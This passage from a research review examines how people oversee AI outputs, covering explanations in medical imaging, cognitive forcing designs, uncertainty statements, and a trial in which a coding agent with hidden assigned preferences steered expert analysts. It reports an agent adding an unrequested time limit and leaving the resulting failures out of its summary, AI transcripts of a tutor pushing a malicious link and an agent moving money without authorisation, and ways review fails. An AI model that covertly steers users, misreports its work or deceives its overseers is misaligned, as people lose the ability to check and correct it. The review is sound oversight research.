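| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses |
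|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

The agreement rates are for correct diagnoses with correct explanations and incorrect diagnoses with incorrect explanations. Only the step-by-step format improved accuracy significantly over no AI. It also outperformed the short format by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7 points.

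Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. The agreement rates support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists with the short format, who saw little reasoning, rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who could read every step. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the agreement rates, was about 1.8 for both of these formats and 0.3 for the list.

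The step-by-step group seems to have gained partly from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it worked step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. Among cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, although this comparison left out cases where the AI's help may have mattered most. A different analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format (p = 0.016). Its advantage over the short format was no longer significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills (p = 0.081).

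Another result suggests that the radiologists paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasoning. When a correct diagnosis came with a flawed step-by-step explanation, they agreed with it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was also correct. They may have recognised that the diagnosis was right and sensibly ignored the flaw, or they may not have noticed the flaw.

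The list did badly, which is surprising because doctors normally work with lists of possible diagnoses. The first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong in seven cases, but in three of these the right one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. That would explain the poor results in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing, but not in the three where it was listed. In those three, the ranking may have influenced physicians more than the options did. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format, so the list's errors may have been harder to recognise.

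No group of radiologists did as well as GPT-4 alone. The radiologists would have made fewer mistakes overall by accepting every diagnosis GPT-4 gave, but then nobody would have caught its errors.

### Explained suggestions in sleep recordings

Some medical work consists of hundreds of small judgments rather than a single diagnosis. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who score sleep recordings. They mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

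Each scorer worked with an AI in four conditions. The AI either only marked likely arousals or also explained its suggestions by showing its confidence over time, its cut-off for marking an event, and which parts of which signals had counted most. The scorers either had the AI's help from the start or scored the recording alone and then used the AI to review their work.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when scorers miss arousals or mark false ones. To allow for differences in the AI's accuracy, they divided each scorer's F1 score by the AI's. By this measure, scorers who used the suggestions for review did about 30% better with explained suggestions than with unexplained ones. The difference was small and not significant when scorers had the suggestions from the start.

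The 30% overstates the difference in the scorers' performance. Their average F1 score during review was 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, an improvement of about 13%. The rest of the 30% comes from dividing their scores by the AI's, which was lower on the recording used with explanations (0.66 compared with 0.75). All eight scorers saw one recording with explanations and a different one without, so the recordings could account for some of the difference.

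It is also unclear what counts as an error in this task. When the experts scored alone, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Kraft and colleagues therefore compared the reviewed recordings with two standards, the marks used to train the AI and a consensus of the experts' unaided marks.

| Standard | Scorers alone (F1) | Scorers after AI review (F1) | AI alone (F1) |
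|---|---|---|---|
| Marks used to train the AI | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Experts' consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI brought the scorers closer to the standard it had learned, but not to the consensus among scorers. Measured against that consensus, each of the eight scorers marked an average of about 13 more true arousals after the review, but also about 34 more false ones. The consensus slightly favours unaided work because it includes each scorer's own marks, but the scorers evidently accepted many suggestions that their colleagues would not have marked.

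Scorers added more events when the AI explained its suggestions than when it didn't. They rarely removed their own marks. Half removed none even with explanations, and only one scorer removed any without them. The explanations may have made scorers somewhat more willing to question their own work, but they mostly seem to have led scorers to accept more of the AI's suggestions.

Scorers tended to count too few arousals compared with the AI's training standard, but this undercounting was about 24 percentage points smaller when they used the AI to review their work afterwards than when they had it from the start. Reviewing afterwards took longer, however, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start. In earlier research on diagnostic support, which Spitzer and colleagues cite, suggestions instead improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis and helped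 very little afterwards. A late suggestion probably biases a physician less, but a physician who has settled on a diagnosis may also ignore a correct suggestion.

### Why the results differ

The wider research on medical imaging looks more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on clinicians' decisions found a positive effect, and only one found a negative effect. But only six studies measured effects on safety, of which two found an improvement and two found harm. Much other research doesn't test these effects. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of AI for bedside and other point-of-care imaging, none of which examined whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

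Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how well clinicians can judge a case without help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 222 physicians. Some were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some of the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists, who then did about as well as the radiologists. The radiologists' improvement of 3.4 points was not significant.

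These two improvements are close enough that radiologists may benefit from marks almost as much as other physicians. The marks also seemed to help radiologists considerably on the most difficult X-ray. This suggests that the benefit depends on how hard the case is for the physician as well as on their speciality, much as the drawn path was most useful in large mazes. However, all of the advice was right, so the experiment shows that marks help physicians accept good advice but did not test whether marks help them reject bad advice.

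Unlike a mark on an X-ray, many medical explanations don't point to something a physician can see. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some cases they saw doses recommended by an AI, with or without a list of the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation.

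The AI's recommendation changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without the explanation and by 85 with it. The explanation was a list of feature weights, and like other such lists, it gave doctors little to check. Some doctors said the listed factors made no physiological sense. That may have been a good reason to doubt the recommendation, but the AI might also have found a pattern doctors don't know about. The experiment couldn't show who was right, because there is no agreed best dose for these patients.

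Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained recommendations. A hospital that asks its staff whether an AI's explanations are useful may therefore learn little about whether the explanations affect treatment.

How obvious an error is also matters. Some of the same researchers later tested dangerous recommendations in a hospital simulation room, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used glasses to record where 19 intensive-care physicians looked. The physicians chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then revise their doses.

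The physicians looked at the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the experiment was too small to test this difference properly. A physician could also have understood an explanation after a single glance.

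The physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. The physicians probably recognised many of the unsafe recommendations as dangerous from the number alone. For fluids, their final doses were about as far from the unsafe recommendations (155 millilitres an hour) as from the safe ones (171), so there is no similar sign that they avoided the unsafe ones. An explanation would be most valuable for errors that a physician can't recognise from the recommendation alone, such as a wrong category for a mammogram or a wrong diagnosis of an uneven mole that looks like cancer. In the mole example, the explanation made the wrong diagnosis look better supported.

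## Ways to present outputs so that people examine them

People often miss an AI's mistakes because they accept its answer, and any accompanying explanation, without much thought. Designers can try to prevent this by changing when people see the answer or what they must do before they can accept it. Researchers call such features "cognitive forcing functions", an idea from medicine, where a checklist or a deliberate pause can stop a doctor from settling on a diagnosis too soon.

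### Thinking before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by listing the ingredients it had recognised and estimating how well each replacement would cut carbohydrates and match the flavour.

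The AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the mistake by comparing its list with the photograph. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of the forcing designs:

- With commit-first, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
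- With a delay, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- With help on request, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| What people saw | Picked the right ingredient, all meals | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| A forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

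When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design picked the right ingredient over three times as often as those who saw the suggestion immediately. They still did much worse than people with no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% without one. On these figures, forcing made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more willing to object (c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2).

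The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best. Forcing also may not work in other settings. In the skin experiments, final accuracy was about the same whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study (sample of 373) of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

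### The costs of forcing

The better the AI, the more waiting a delay requires for each extra error corrected. Suppose a 30-second wait lets people correct 19 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, the average gain across the forcing designs (27% minus 8%). Over 100 suggestions, people wait for 50 minutes. If 25 of the suggestions are wrong, they correct about five more errors, or one for every ten minutes of waiting. If only five are wrong, they correct about one more in the whole 50 minutes. They can use the wait to think about the problem, but few employers would accept a 50-minute wait to correct one minor error.

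Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help most. A system could identify these decisions from its uncertainty and information about the person. This would save time, but it would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

People may also like forcing designs less. The paper concludes that people liked the most effective designs least, but the average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were often not significant. The main evidence is that people who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could appear with any design, because people who trust an AI more are more likely to follow its wrong advice.

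The benefits also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half based on their answers to a short questionnaire. The table shows how well each half did when the AI was wrong.

| Need for cognition | Right ingredient to remove, without and with forcing | Best overall replacement, without and with forcing |
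|---|---|---|
| High | 8% → 29% | 2% → 11% |
| Low | 9% → 26% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

Both groups became much better at finding the ingredient the AI had missed, but only the half who enjoyed thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which also required choosing the best replacement. That half also gave the forcing designs lower ratings for trust and preference than the ordinary designs. The other half rated both kinds of design about the same.

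The study of violence risk found a similar divide, with forcing least effective among people low in need for cognition. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study of 1,000 students who used ChatGPT, in which a general willingness to think mattered more than wanting to know whether a particular claim was accurate. If these findings hold, forcing may be least useful to the people who most need help questioning an output.

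It is also unclear whether the benefits last. Researchers have mostly tested these designs within single sessions, as De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. After months of use, a busy reviewer might enter any guess in a commit-first form just to reach the AI's answer.

### Leaving part of the reasoning to the reader

Commit-first is hard to use when an AI does most of the work. An analyst who had to write her own sales report before reading the AI agent's version would save no time by using the agent. Other designs show people some of the AI's work but leave part of the reasoning to them.

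One way is to give a partial explanation, which leaves gaps for the reader to fill. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full explanation.

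This fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy. If a full explanation lets someone see a mistake quickly, leaving out part of it only adds work. A partial explanation might work better when the full one is persuasive but hard to check, as some written explanations are.

For long outputs, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) proposes making people examine the AI's plan instead of its finished work. Explanations make a long document longer, while a plan shows the approach and assumptions in a form that is easier to review. If the analyst's agent plans to leave out returned goods, she can object before it calculates anything. But the plan doesn't show her whether the agent followed it.

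An explanation can also take the form of a question. For example, the AI can ask whether one case is enough to support a conclusion, instead of telling someone that the argument is flawed because it generalises from one case. Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got ordinary explanations or no help. This is promising, but the AI in the experiment was always right, so the study did not test whether questions help people find flaws in the AI's own arguments.

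Contrastive explanations address the mistake a person is likely to make. If most people would remove the beans from a meal, the AI explains why removing the rice is better than removing the beans, not just why rice is high in carbohydrates. In a 2025 study of 628 people by Buçinca and another group of researchers, contrastive explanations improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own, compared with ordinary explanations, without making their decisions with the AI less accurate. Better skills should help people notice an AI's errors later. But a contrastive explanation still supports the AI's choice, so it could lead someone to abandon a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

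### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision-support systems stop recommending a single answer. Warren and colleagues describe his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, as giving evidence for and against each possible answer. A doctor who suspects melanoma could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for a harmless mole. This would avoid one-sided explanations like those in the skin experiments.

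Tests so far have had mixed results. In 2024 Thao Le, Miller and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence about each option than when given a recommendation. People given the evidence relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also slightly underused it when it was right. In Benk and Miller's word-list experiment, exploring the evidence with AI help did not make people more accurate, but it also did not shift their threshold, whereas a recommendation did.

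Evaluative AI also has a drawback that grows as the AI improves. If a system is right far more often than the person using it, hiding its recommendation withholds its most useful output. The person must also read evidence about several options, including some that are plainly wrong. The approach therefore seems best suited to decisions where the person knows enough to weigh the evidence and avoiding a mistake is worth the extra time.

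### Two suggested answers or several smaller questions

A compromise is to show more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult questions about facts, long texts and science, and on transcripts in which people judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini helped the participants, and the researchers used the questions on which it was least confident.

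Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI divided each question into about nine parts. These participants had to answer the parts the AI was unsure about, roughly a fifth of them, and the AI then combined all the answers into one. The table shows how often the final answers were right.

| Help | When the AI alone was right (46 questions) | When the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) |
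|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people two suggested answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on questions it got wrong. The paper attributes this difference to overreliance, and notes that people adopted a suggestion in 61% of cases where the AI was wrong. But the small gain in those cases means the suggestions did no harm on average. The gain could also be smaller there because neither suggestion was right on some of those questions. The two gains may not really differ, since a rough calculation from the paper's intervals puts the difference between −2 and 26 points.

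Participants also tended to favour the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses may have done something similar.

Smaller questions did not produce the same uneven pattern, but they also did not significantly improve accuracy on either set of questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest that overreliance was lower because people answered without seeing the AI's answers. But their paper also describes a screen that displayed the AI's proposed answer to each part, so the experiment is poor evidence that hiding an AI's answers makes people judge more independently.

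How the AI divided the question mattered a lot. The method helped with questions that required several separate facts that people could look up. But on graduate-level science questions, which required people to consider many constraints together, the final answer was right for only one of 12, compared with half when people had no help.

The method got every question about deception wrong, although there were few. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payments. It was confident enough to answer all 14 itself,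 so people answered none.

A person who sees only the parts an AI has marked as uncertain cannot easily challenge how it framed the task, which is a serious weakness for oversight. To help people spot deception, the researchers suggest showing them the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the context.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Telling people to be careful would be much easier than changing the system. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Check the box!* with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, the participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

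The dashboard made three mistakes per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read an explanation of how the system worked, a warning that similar systems had made errors, and an instruction to check all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasons.

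| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Seconds spent on applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first and second job | Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 15 | 4.10, 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 32 | 4.39, 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 18 | 4.16, 4.19 | 4.16 |

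The warning led people to check more in some ways, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. They still rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group with basic instructions rated theirs. A warning may therefore make people more confident in their decisions without making those decisions better.

The evidence for extra checking is also patchy. The researchers compared time, clicks and pages visited at several levels of the dashboard, and only four comparisons showed a significant increase. On average, people who received the warning spent less time on the applicants' main pages than people with basic instructions. However, the warning could do little to improve choices, because people with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. A warning might help more with errors that people usually miss.

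The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but did not significantly change how much they checked or whom they chose. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may decide better when they are responsible for how they decide than when they are responsible for the outcome. That doesn't fully explain the result, since the people who were reminded expected to answer questions about their reasoning. Participants in all groups may also have felt evaluated by the researchers, which would have weakened the effect of the reminder.

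Earlier flight simulations summarised by Kupfer and colleagues had better results. Making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. In another simulation, people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. However, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

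People may learn more from seeing an actual error than from a general warning. In the life-support simulation, all the students knew that the aid could be wrong, but those who had seen it fail early on were less likely to accept its later mistake. An employer could provide this experience safely by including known errors in training.

Kupfer and colleagues also varied the dashboard. Half the participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the first screen but did not make better choices.

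### Statements of uncertainty from the model

Developers can also train a model to point out the limits of its work. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models asks them to be open about how confident they are and honest about what they did and did not do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, advised models to mention their uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does.

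Some evidence suggests that users respond to such statements. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Small changes in wording may therefore affect whether people take a statement of doubt seriously. In the meal experiment, participants who also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

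Statements of uncertainty can help people find errors only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For GPT-5-mini, the figure was about 0.8 on a broad set of questions but about 0.5, no better than chance, on the questions about deception. Rewording or rescaling the model's confidence on the deception questions would not have helped people find its mistakes.

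Telling users what a model did not check could be more useful than a general statement of doubt. If an agent reports that it took exchange rates from an old file without confirming them, the analyst knows where to look and can check the work with less effort. Links to sources also show people where to look, but they only help those who open them.

People also need to know when they can't judge a subject themselves. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, argue that cognitive forcing assumes people recognise this, although an expert can easily misjudge a neighbouring field. They propose giving the model a profile of the user's expertise, so that it states its uncertainty and limits more often in fields where the user is weak.

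In a pilot with four models, this changed the models' behaviour as intended. Given the profile of an expert in language technology, the models added such cautions to one of 30 answers about computing and all 30 about medicine and law. Given a literature professor's profile, they added cautions to all 30 answers about computing and none of the 30 about the humanities.

Yang and Ma did not test whether the cautions affected users. A caution on every medical answer might remind a computer scientist to ask a doctor, but it can't help her tell which answers are wrong. She may also start to ignore it, as people often do with warnings they see every time.

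## Expert work done through AI agents

Most of the systems in the experiments so far gave one answer to one question, but an AI agent can take a dataset and a goal and return a finished report. The result depends on many choices the agent made, such as which records to drop, what to measure and which statistical method to use. These choices can greatly change the result even when none is a mistake. When 73 teams of researchers analysed the same data, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

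An analyst who does the work herself knows which choices she made. If she delegates it to an AI agent, she usually reads a summary written by that same agent. Marginally Interesting (2026), a researcher's blog, gives a small example in which an agent added a 30-second time limit to some simulations, although nobody had asked for one. Nine of the 20 cases ran out of time, and the summary left this out. A reader of such a summary could believe that all 20 cases finished, even if every sentence in it were true.

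Nesta, a British innovation charity that uses coding agents, notes that checking delegated work also takes more time when teams haven't explored the problem themselves.

In about 400,000 coding-agent sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the decisions about execution. This gives some support to the common assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this view as one in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. However, a person can make a planning decision just by agreeing to what the agent suggests.

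### A trial with professional analysts

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts make such decisions themselves. In their randomised trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of an action or programme, worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour.

A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a paid advisory service, and about 40% had enrolled. Its board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The service had to raise farm productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. Each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

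For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view and make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way. The last column of the table comes from 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

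| Decision | Options | Chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% that chance would produce. The paper also measures the effect of the agent's preference directly:

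effect = P(analyst chooses A | agent favours A) − P(analyst chooses A | agent favours B)

This came to 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 60 to 83. If nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever side the agent took. Half of those choices matched the coin by chance, which brings the total that matched to about 86% (72 + 14).

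KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the rest, analysts did at least one of these things, so they were more active than the 86% might suggest, but they still mostly sided with the agent.

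In 38 cases, analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. The reported difference of 53 points is smaller than the 72-point effect across all decisions, so having a view beforehand may reduce the agent's influence somewhat. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to form a view first, and people who do so unprompted may be harder to persuade anyway.

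One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before using the agent. The agent argued for a different option on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted both changes in a single short reply. Requiring the analyst to commit to a plan before consulting the agent would have made no difference, because the analyst had already done so.

### How the earlier choices shaped the recommendation

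The agent also argued for or against a rollout, depending on a coin flip. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of the analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it opposed one. The paper reports an effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers think the analysts had less left to judge by then, because the estimate was already above or below the board's threshold.

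The earlier decisions seem to have had much more influence. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore have examined the agent's final advice carefully and still have made the recommendation predicted by the earlier coin flips.

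After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the other. Most remembered their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had chosen differently at least once (73).

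The analysts were not necessarily hiding the agent's role. They were asked for reasons, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally repeat it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading their written reasons could not have told which judgements were the analysts' own.

### Honest reasons for one side

The analysts in this trial got honest reasons, had the training to assess them and could ask the agent anything, yet they rarely chose differently. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept automated results only because nobody gives them reasons.

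The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Even if someone checks every detail of a correct argument for measuring yield per hectare, they won't learn that an equally good argument exists for measuring yield per unit of cost. The similar images in the skin experiment also left out the case for any other diagnosis, because they all shared the AI's diagnosis.

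We also don't know how much the agent's reasons influenced the analysts. The agent gave reasons to every analyst, so the trial can't show whether people would have followed it just as often, or stopped to think, if it had named an option without arguing for it.

Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not overreliance in the usual sense. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses little by taking the one a colleague recommends. The board has more to lose, because it may adopt or abandon the service without knowing that another defensible analysis would have led to the opposite advice. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice this either.

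The instructions to take a side probably made the agent more one-sided than it normally is, but it is not neutral without them. When the researchers ran it with no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent may argue less firmly, but it will tend to steer all its users in the same direction. If the 73 research teams had all followed one such agent, their results might have agreed much more closely, even though the data would have been no clearer.

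The trial was also limited to one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to give little weight to a borderline result like the one for the final recommendation.

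### The analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without using the agent. Six of them made mistakes serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it. According to 凤凰网, the 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

These 11 chose not to use the agent, so they were not a randomised comparison group, and they may have been less skilled or less interested in the task. Even so, the difference is large, and the agent plausibly prevented some mistakes in code and method. If it did, the same agent could make an analysis more reliable where there is a right answer and take over the analyst's judgement where there isn't. Banning agents to protect that judgement would also give up the gain in reliability.

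Herdağdelen and colleagues propose changing how agents present choices. An agent could point out each decision as it comes up, give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. They also suggest that organisations decide which judgements people need to make themselves and set aside time for them.

The trial didn't test any of these ideas. Asking for the user's view first seems the least certain to work, since analysts who already had a view gave it up in 60% of disagreements. Arguing for both sides would at least supply what was missing, although people given evidence for each option have sometimes done no better than people given a recommendation.

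Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests telling the agent in its standing instructions to state its choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he also wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent could help a great deal with this. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent that has written the code for one can probably run the other 15 quickly. If the service passes the board's threshold in 15 of the 16, the choices hardly matter. If it passes in eight, the analyst knows she has to make a judgement and which decisions it depends on.

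### Plans, logs and summaries

A coding agent may give developers a plan before it starts, a log of its actions as it works, and a summary at the end, and it can run tests on the finished code. Developers can use all of these as a kind of explanation of the work, but any of them can be misleading.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversee AI agents. To save time, these developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

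The shortcuts are understandable because the full record is so long. It can include the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selected, the instructions it passed to them and its messages to other agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce this material faster than anyone can review it, and that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. Agents also ask for permission repeatedly, and people who keep approving these requests stop paying close attention to them.

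A plan is easier to read, but the agent writes it before running into any difficulties. In the simulation example, a plan might have listed the 20 cases but omitted the time limit, because the agent might have added the limit only while writing the code. The log would have recorded the limit and the nine failures, probably among hundreds of other lines. The researcher was most likely to read the summary, which left out both.

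Passing tests are better evidence than a plan because they show something about the code itself. How strong that evidence is depends on how many faults the tests catch. Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes an agent makes are faulty, and that the tests stop 12 of the faulty changes and none of the sound ones. Of the 88 changes that pass, eight are faulty, or about 9%. Suppose instead that the agent also wrote the tests, and misunderstood the task in the same way both times. If the tests then stop only two faulty changes, 18 of the 98 that pass are faulty, or about 18%. In both cases, the developer sees the same message that all tests have passed.

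As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking the agent's summary against the raw log. This check could have shown that nine simulations had timed out and that the summary omitted this. It would take far less work than reading the whole log, but it can find only what the log contains. It would not reveal, for example, that the agent had misunderstood the purpose of the simulations.

They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once, so a reviewer can judge related changes together instead of approving them one by one. Another idea is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. That would measure the reviewer's hit rate, which ordinary approval records can't do because nobody knows how many errors the reviewed work contained. Whoever runs the test would also have to count false alarms.

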